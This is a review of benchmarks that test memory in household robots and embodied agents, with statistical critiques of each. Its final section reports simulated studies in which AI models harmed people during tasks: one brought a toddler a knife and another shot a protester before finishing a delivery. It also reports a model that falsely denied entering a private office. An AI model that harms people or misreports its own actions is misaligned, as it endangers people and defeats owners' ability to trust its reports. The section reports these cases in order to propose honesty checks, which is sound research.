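| What Gemini 2.0 Flash received | One clue | Several clues |
|---|---|---|
| All the images | 35.4% | 37.1% |
| All the images, with the goals and actions | 83.0% | 62.7% |
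| A text summary of the run | 56.2% | 41.0% |

Gemini received every image in both of the first two rows, so the improvement came from the written goals and actions. In Watch-and-Help, a list of actions also helped Bob more than a series of scenes did.

In the acting test, the agent receives the earlier history and carries out the final instruction. The best version, based on Qwen2.5-VL, succeeded at 23.1% of the "go to" stages, 2.6% of the "pick up" stages and none of the "put" stages. Its overall score of 11.5% therefore appears to measure completed stages rather than finished tasks.

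Training with a longer window helped a little, raising the agent's overall score from 6.4% with 32,000 tokens to 9.2% with 128,000. But an average test run contains about 912,000 tokens, so even the larger window covers only about a seventh of it. An agent limited to that window would no longer have the early object in its history when it reached the final instruction.

Kim and Ammanabrolu say the final task requires the agent to use its history. Their main comparison doesn't establish this, because it doesn't include an agent that sees only the current view. Such an agent could look around the room for the tomato again. The questions are better evidence that the agent needs memory, since searching the room can't reveal how many times someone moved a credit card.

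### EMBER-Bench: what past mishaps mean for the next action

*EMBER-Bench*, released in October 2026, tests memory with multiple-choice questions about first-person videos of people doing chores, and the model never acts. It has 189 tasks and 699 questions, most of them about what the person should do next.

If someone knocks cucumber slices onto the floor, throws them away and wipes up, the kitchen looks tidy, but the person still has to slice another cucumber. Other questions involve tracking ordinary progress or noticing that someone else has moved an object.

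The researchers tested whether the questions needed memory by giving models only the goal and the current image. The models answered 26.5% of the next-action questions correctly on average, compared with 25% by guessing. This result is partly by design, because the team revised or removed questions that models could answer without the history.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model, scored 30.3% on these questions with only the current image and 58.4% with the video, a gain of 28 points. Two people averaged 97.8% with the video. If people would also do little better than guessing without it, the full gain from remembering the video is closer to 70 points.

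On a subset of 151 questions about choosing the next action, average accuracy rose from 25.6% for the third with the shortest video histories to 38.9% for the third with the longest. The paper suggests that differences between the tasks may explain the increase, so it isn't evidence that more history helps. But it does show that a video's length is a poor measure of a question's difficulty.

To find out what six models were missing, the researchers gave them more information on the same 151 questions. A written log of earlier actions raised accuracy by 1.6 points on average. Adding an explanation of each mishap's cause and consequences raised it by another 13.0 points. The models' errors came more often from failing to work out what an event meant for the next action than from missing the fact that it had happened.

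A second set of questions supports this. For each of the 151 decisions, models were told the correct action and had to identify the earlier event that made it necessary. In the first set, they chose the right action 33.6% of the time when they had identified the event and 34.2% when they hadn't. Asking Gemini 3.8 Flash to consider whether an earlier event still mattered raised its accuracy from 47.0% to 55.0%, but two other models showed no clear improvement.

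### RoboCasa-Long: several minutes of kitchen work

RoboCasa-Long, from November 2026, tests memory in more ordinary kitchen work and requires the robot to act. *MOST* (2026) introduces the benchmark along with a memory system, also called MOST. The benchmark's three tasks are packing fruit from several counters, preparing breakfast, and cleaning up after a meal. Human demonstrations average 3.8 minutes.

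MOST turns the robot's camera images into one compact memory entry every 0.8 seconds. During training, it learns to predict the current sub-task and the state of each relevant object from these entries, such as "mug in hand" or "kettle on the tray". It also learns to predict what comes next. The researchers compared it with the same robot policy without memory and with a version that stored images but had no training on task states. Each attempted 90 runs:

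| | Full-task success | Average furthest progress |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0% | 20.8% |
| Stored images | 0% | 28.8% |
| MOST | 6.7% | 42.2% |

MOST's 6.7% success rate comes from six successful runs. If two policies were equally good and the runs were independent, one of them would get all six successes about 3% of the time. The difference in progress is more informative, because so few runs succeeded. But these results don't show that the tasks are impossible without memory, since a robot that forgets which counters it has cleared could go back and check them.

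MOST might also have done better simply because its extra training labels taught it more about the tasks. The researchers tested this on 16 shorter RoboCasa365 tasks, with 480 runs per version:

| What the policy used | Full-task success |
|---|---|
| The current view | 57.9% |
| The current view, with training on task states | 56.5% |
| Stored images | 63.3% |
| Stored images, with training on task states | 65.2% |
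| Stored images, with training on current and future task states (MOST) | 68.8% |

The labels didn't help without a history, so MOST's advantage depends on having one. The robot still completed 58% of runs from the current view alone, so memory could raise success by at most 42 points. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, which makes MOST's 11-point lead over the policy without memory well supported and its 5-point lead over stored images less certain.

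MOST's advantage over stored images was larger on the longer half of these tasks than on the shorter half. Each half had only eight tasks, so the evidence is limited, but it supports part of the case for longer tests. In ordinary kitchen work, longer tasks may require a robot to keep track of more.

The researchers also had a real robot move one, two or three bananas between tables and then press a button. The robot had to turn away from one table to face the other, so it couldn't always see how many bananas it had moved. It succeeded in 2 of 30 trials without memory, 11 with stored images and 13 with MOST. A record of earlier images clearly helped, but the difference between the two kinds of memory could easily be chance.

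## What does a home demand over days that a single episode cannot show?

In a single episode, a robot that forgets where it saw a mug can usually go and look for it again. Over several days in one home, more of what it needs to know can't be recovered by looking around, such as what someone asked for on Monday. Benchmarks that reset the home after each chore can't test whether a robot remembers such things, however long the chore is.

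### What a reset removes

| What the reset removes | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made while the robot was away | Someone moves the scissors from the desk to the kitchen overnight | The robot says they are on the desk |
| Facts that later events have overwritten | A guest turns the thermostat up from 19°C | The robot can't put it back |
| Habits | The family eats at 6:00 on football days and at 7:30 on other days | Dinner is late for football |
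| Promises | On Monday, the robot agreed to put the bins out on Thursday | The bins stay in |
| Lessons from mistakes | The handle of the blue pan came loose last week | The robot lifts the pan by its handle again |

In most of these cases, a robot fails because it forgets, but in the scissors case it fails because it relies on yesterday's memory, which is now out of date.

How much harm an old memory does depends on how the robot uses it. Suppose some keys could be in any of ten places, and the robot remembers seeing them in one. If there is a probability q that they are still there, and they are otherwise equally likely to be in any of the other nine, a robot that checks the remembered place first will check this many places on average:

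q × 1 + (1 − q) × 6 = 6 − 5q

Suppose a robot is looking for keys that could be in any of ten places, and q is the chance that they are still where it last saw them. Without memory, the robot checks 5.5 places on average. If it checks the remembered place first, the average falls to 1.5 when q is 90% and to 3.5 when q is 50%. Even when q is 10%, which is no better than chance, the robot loses nothing by checking there first. But if someone asks where the keys are and the robot answers from memory without looking, it is wrong half the time when q is 50%. A robot therefore needs to know how far to trust old information, and in a freshly reset home it has no old information to use.

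### Three times for one coffee machine

WorldLines, which Zhang and colleagues released in June 2026, tests what an agent knows after several days in a simulated household. One of its questions is about a coffee machine:

- **May 1, 20:10.** Bob sets his weekend coffee routine to 08:30.
- **May 3, 23:42.** Exhausted after work, Bob sets the kitchen coffee timer to 04:00 by mistake.
- **May 4, 06:55.** The robot corrects the timer to 07:00, Bob's weekday time.

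At 07:05, someone asks what time Bob mistakenly set and what time the robot changed it to. The answer is 04:00 and 07:00.

The robot can't work this out by inspecting the machine, which now shows only the corrected time. Similar questions would need different information:

| Question | Answer | Is looking at the timer enough? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the timer set to now? | 07:00 | Yes |
| What did Bob set it to by mistake? | 04:00 | No, the robot has overwritten it |
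| When does Bob want coffee on Saturday? | 08:30 | No, the timer shows the weekday time |

Mem0, a memory system that stores snippets of text, retrieved the weekend routine and the robot's correction but not the mistake. The agent using it answered that Bob had set the timer to 08:30. All three events involve Bob, coffee and a time, so a search for similar text can easily return the wrong one.

In this example, a timer set to 04:00 would presumably have started the coffee almost three hours before the robot corrected the setting. WorldLines treats the timer as a setting that people and robots can change, so its account of that morning includes the wrong time but not the coffee that would have brewed and gone cold.

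### How WorldLines makes and checks its histories

Each history takes place in a home from the Habitat simulator, with objects, furniture and devices selected by people. A language model invents projects, which are themes that affect the household for days or weeks. In one, Alice spends two weeks on morning exercise and healthy breakfasts. The model then plans how each project develops and divides the days into sessions. In some sessions, a person changes things while the robot is elsewhere and can't see them do it.

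Within a session, a "director" model sets the scene, and other models play the people and the robot. They propose actions from a list of eight, such as opening a cupboard, handing someone an object or changing a device's settings. An ordinary program checks each proposal, and only valid actions change the recorded state of the home. For example, a person can't pick up a cup from another room or while holding something else.

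WorldLines has a state that persists from one day to the next. At the end of each day, the system notes what has changed, what people prefer and which plans remain unfinished. The next day starts with those notes and with the home as people left it.

The questions come from these recorded events. Software sets a cutoff time and determines the answer and the evidence for it. A language model then puts the question into ordinary English, and people check that the evidence supports the answer and that the agent could have known it before the cutoff.

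These checks make a history consistent but not necessarily typical. In their prompts, Zhang and colleagues ask for tiredness, visitors, device problems and misunderstandings, so a week in WorldLines may be more eventful than a week in most homes.

### What the robot saw and what it heard

Zhang and colleagues also built a memory system called ObsMem, which keeps what the robot saw separate from what people told it. If the robot puts a laptop on the sofa, ObsMem stores both the event and the laptop's location. If Bob says the laptop is on the sofa, ObsMem stores that Bob said so, but treats this as less reliable than what the robot saw. It stores nothing about events the robot neither saw nor heard.

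It keeps four kinds of record:

| Record | Contents | What happens when something changes |
|---|---|---|
| Events | What the robot saw and heard | ObsMem adds the new event and keeps the old ones |
| States | The current and past values of each fact, such as the laptop's location | The new value becomes current, and the old one stays in the history |
| Beliefs | How far the robot can trust each current value | Trust falls if something may have changed the fact |
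| Commitments | Requests, reminders, promises and schedules | They remain available for later questions and plans |

The belief record has four levels of trust. A belief is contradicted if any evidence conflicts with it. Otherwise, it is uncertain if many later events could have changed the fact, or if somewhat fewer could have but those events involved several people. If neither label applies, the belief is stale if even one later event could have changed the fact, or if the robot knows it only from someone's report. Any other belief is fresh.

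For example, the robot can be confident about where the laptop is just after putting it down. If Bob then spends an hour alone in the room, the laptop may have moved, so the robot should become less certain. A real robot would need some sign that Bob had been there, such as the sound of a door. WorldLines labels who could observe each event, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot would have to get this information from its own sensors and software.

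### How well the memory systems did

Zhang and colleagues compared ObsMem with four other memory systems on 310 questions. Every system received the same history and passed at most five records to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which wrote the answers, and GPT-4o graded them. On a sample of 80, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of five human graders 87.5% of the time.

| Memory system | Average grade (0 to 1) | Fully correct answers | Found a relevant session | Share of the needed events found |
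|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObsMem | 0.71 | 69% | 88% | 54% |
| A-mem | 0.58 | 53% | 84% | 36% |
| Mem0 | 0.55 | 53% | 82% | 38% |
| GraphMem | 0.46 | 39% | 81% | 24% |
| MemoryOS | 0.31 | 29% | 45% | 9% |

Most of the systems usually found a relevant part of the history but missed many of the events in it. An agent may remember the right evening without knowing which of that evening's six changes matters.

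ObsMem's 16-point lead in fully correct answers is about four times its standard error if the questions are independent. The real uncertainty is larger, because several questions can come from one history. ObsMem was strongest on questions about changing objects and devices. On the 65 questions about timing, A-mem's average grade was 0.69, slightly better than ObsMem's 0.67.

It's less clear that ObsMem won because it separates seeing from hearing. Zhang and colleagues removed parts of it one at a time and tested each version on 62 questions. The average grade fell from 0.70 to 0.65 without the beliefs, to 0.60 without the states, and to 0.44 without the language model that picks the final evidence from the search results. The rival systems kept their own ways of choosing records, so better selection may explain much of ObsMem's lead.

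Six of those 62 questions were about changes the robot didn't see happen. The full version of ObsMem earned 5 of 18 points on them, and the version without beliefs earned none. Six questions are too few to measure the benefit of beliefs, but even the best system did badly on hidden changes, which happen constantly in a shared home.

The limit of five records also prevents the model from reading the whole history, which would be the simplest alternative. Reading everything might work well for a few days of events, but it would become slow and expensive over months.

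WorldLines also has a planning test, but it contains only 21 tasks. Each task needs about eight actions and depends on about three remembered facts, such as whether a container is open. ObsMem's plans scored 0.68 on average, and A-mem's scored 0.54. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, which is plausible, that gap is only about one and a half times its standard error.

WorldLines grades written plans for consistency, order and use of memory, but no agent has to carry them out. It therefore tests how well a system answers questions and writes plans based on a simulated past, but not whether the robot would notice the changes through its own camera or complete the chores.

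### Favourite cups and daily routines

The agent does have to act in MEMENTO, a test of how well agents use what they know about a person, introduced in *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2025). The agent does the same chore twice. In the first stage, the instruction contains everything it needs, such as that the blue cup is the user's favourite and should go on the table. In the second stage, the home and the goal are the same, but the instruction mentions only "my favourite cup", and there is a red cup next to the blue one. The drop in success between the stages measures how well the agent uses its memory.

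Some second-stage tasks combine two memories from different earlier tasks. The published percentages match a split of the dataset's 438 tasks into 201 first-stage tasks, 201 second-stage tasks that need one memory, and 36 that need two.

If using two memories is simply two separate chances to fail, success should be roughly the square of the success rate with one. The fourth column of this table shows that prediction:

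| Model | Told everything | Needs one memory | Needs two: predicted | Needs two: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 85.1% | 72% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 63.7% | 41% | 33.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 91.0% | 67.2% | 45% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 90.0% | 66.7% | 44% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 68.5% | 35.0% | 12% | 8.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7b | 53.2% | 27.4% | 8% | 5.6% |

All six models did worse in the second stage, when they had to remember. The tasks barely got longer, because the goals were the same. GPT-4o made about 16 decisions per task in both stages, but its success rate fell by 10 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made about 16 in the first stage and slightly fewer in the second, and its success rate fell by 30 points. This is good evidence that a test can demand much more of an agent's memory without giving it a longer chore.

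Kwon and colleagues attribute the larger drop on two-memory tasks to agents failing to coordinate their memories. That seems right for Llama-3.1-70b. The other five models came within about one standard error of the prediction, so much of their drop may come from having twice as much to get right. But all five fell below the prediction, which suggests that combining memories may itself add some difficulty. The prediction is rough because the memories in the two kinds of task may not be equally difficult.

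The models did well on facts about single objects, such as which cup belongs to whom. They did much worse on routines, such as everything the user sets out for working at home. They often relied on common sense. When the user asked for an "afternoon refresh setup", an agent guessed a jug and a cup without consulting its memory, and happened to be right. Such guesses would be less helpful to a user with unusual habits.

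MEMENTO makes remembering easier than it would be in a home. The correct memory is always among the five the agent receives, and the agent has perfect perception and ready-made movement skills. Even so, adding more memories made the agents perform worse. Summarising the memories helped little and sometimes hurt smaller models, because the full records of past chores also served as worked examples. A separate, organised profile of the user worked much better.

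These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher. MEMENTO also carries over only facts about the person from one chore to the next. Each chore starts from a prepared scene, so the agent doesn't face changes that people make between chores, such as borrowing the favourite cup overnight.

### Five rounds of practice

A robot can also carry over what it has learned about doing a job. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes AA-Robotics-Sim, in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot on ten tasks, mostly household jobs such as watering plants and loading a washing machine.

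For each task, a model gets five practice episodes in a row, each in a new scene. It keeps only the notes and code it wrote. Artificial Analysis then tests it in ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. Each test starts from a fresh copy of those files, so the model can't learn from one test to the next.

AA-Robotics-Sim tests lessons about skills rather than knowledge of one home. Its rooms change, so a note on how to grip a kettle could help, but a note that the cups are on the left would be useless.

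| Model | Score out of 100 | Successful episodes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

All these results were measured after practice, so they don't show how much the practice helped. Astra scored perfectly on the toy piano, the abacus and a conveyor-belt task, but it might have managed some of those without any notes. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to run the same model in the same scenes with and without its files.

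The failures limit how much practice can have helped. Across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, so practice can have raised the success rate there by at most about 6 percentage points. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine, so five rounds of practice were not enough for that task, whatever the models wrote down.

### Thirty real homes

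Real homes contain other people's belongings and lack the artificial tidiness of simulated ones, so testing in them might seem to solve the problem. Figure, a robotics company, rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test Helix 2.5, the model that controls its humanoid robot. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the aim was to find out whether a humanoid could "enter a home it has never seen and immediately get to work".

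Tencent Technology's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report, describes the rules of Figure's housework test. The robot had to put away 13 to 15 toys, fold a towel into a basket or make a bed. Figure gave no partial credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had trained it on all three chores elsewhere.

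The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A version without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour succeeded in 9%, a gap far too large to be chance. The 56% result is impressive for a first visit to a home, but Salvador (2026) points out in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that it still falls well short of dependable housework.

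The chores in Figure's videos were short. Tidying a room took about a minute and a half, and folding four towels took just over five minutes, according to Zhidx's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

Figure also reset the scene before every trial and kept the model fixed. It ran an average of 14 trials in each home, so a robot could in principle have learned where the furniture was and which doorway was narrow. The overall success rate doesn't show whether the robot did better on its last trial in a home than on its first.

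Trials like these measure how little a robot needs to know about a home before it starts, which matters most on the first day. After a month, the owner would expect it to know where the towels go without being told. Figure could test whether the robot learns such things by leaving it in each of the same 30 homes for a week, with people living there as usual and nobody resetting anything.

### A parcel in the middle of the laundry

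The household event at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026 came a little closer to a normal day. In a smart apartment, robots from 38 teams could earn 75 points for tidying the living room, 100 for folding clothes, and 125 for washing laundry and hanging it up (Tao, 2026, *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*).

While the robot was working, a voice told it that a parcel had arrived. It had to stop, bring the parcel inside, and then resume its chore. Few of the simulated benchmarks include this kind of interruption. When the robot returns, it can see which shirts it has folded, but perhaps not whether it has already added the detergent.

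Teams could prepare a routine for collecting parcels because the organisers had built that interruption into the event. The apartment test also covered only one visit, so a robot didn't have to remember a task it had been given the day before.

Other events in Beijing lasted longer. In a hotel, robots had 30 minutes to deliver luggage, restock a room, remove the dirty linen and make the bed. In a library, they had 30 minutes to collect returned books, shelve them and correct misplaced ones.

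In the household and hotel events, a run that needed human help received half its points. A robot that earned 240 points but needed one intervention scored 120, less than a robot that earned 130 without help. Under Figure's stricter rule, one safety intervention failed the trial. Both rules reward independence, but neither shows how often a robot would need help over a whole day.

In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University suggests measuring how long a robot can work before someone has to step in. Short events give only a rough idea of this. Suppose one robot needs help every 40 minutes on average and another every four hours, with interventions equally likely at any moment:

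| Average time between interventions | Chance of a 30-minute run without help | Interventions in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 47% | 12 |
| 4 hours | 88% | 2 |

The weaker robot could get through a half-hour event unaided and still interrupt its owner a dozen times a day.

### Damage and false reports

The Beijing organisers also deducted points for collisions and dropped items, whereas most simulated household tests score only the final state. In ALFRED, an agent that breaks a plate on its way to the microwave still gets full marks for heating the potato. If a BEHAVIOR task requires every bottle to be in the bin, a robot that also throws away someone's phone still meets the goal.

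Ordinary work changes a home. Cooking, for example, uses up food and dirties a pan. Benchmark designers therefore can't require everything else to stay the same and have to decide which changes are acceptable. Some have done so for particular jobs. In AA-Robotics-Sim, a robot may spill up to 20% of the water when watering plants, but only 5% when making pour-over coffee.

A reset also hides habits that are harmless once but cause problems when repeated. FILM's slicing plan left the knife in the sink, which caused no problem in a single episode. In a home with four knives where nobody washes up, four such chores would leave all the knives in the sink.

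Some harms don't show in the final state of the room. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first with written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the hypotheticals, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, which a list of goal conditions would catch only if its designer had thought of it.

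In 62 of 100 runs of another scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. If the robot is back in the corridor by the end, a check of its final position won't detect the entry. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these figures don't estimate how often such failures would happen in real homes. But they do show that a model can give a false account of its own actions, which a check of the room alone would miss.

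*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) reports a more extreme case from outside the home, in which GPT-5.6 shot a protester in 21 of 30 simulated runs and then continued its delivery. A score based only on the parcel's arrival would not reflect the shooting.

False reports do more damage in a home that isn't reset after each task. If a robot wrongly says it has locked the back door, the owner may go to bed without checking, and if the robot also records the door as locked in its own notes, it may not check either.

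Simulators keep a full record of what the robot did, so a program could fairly easily ask the robot about the chore afterwards and compare its answers with that record. WorldLines already does something similar, since its coffee-timer question is partly about the robot's own correction. Designers could add questions whose honest answer is less welcome, such as who broke the missing glass.
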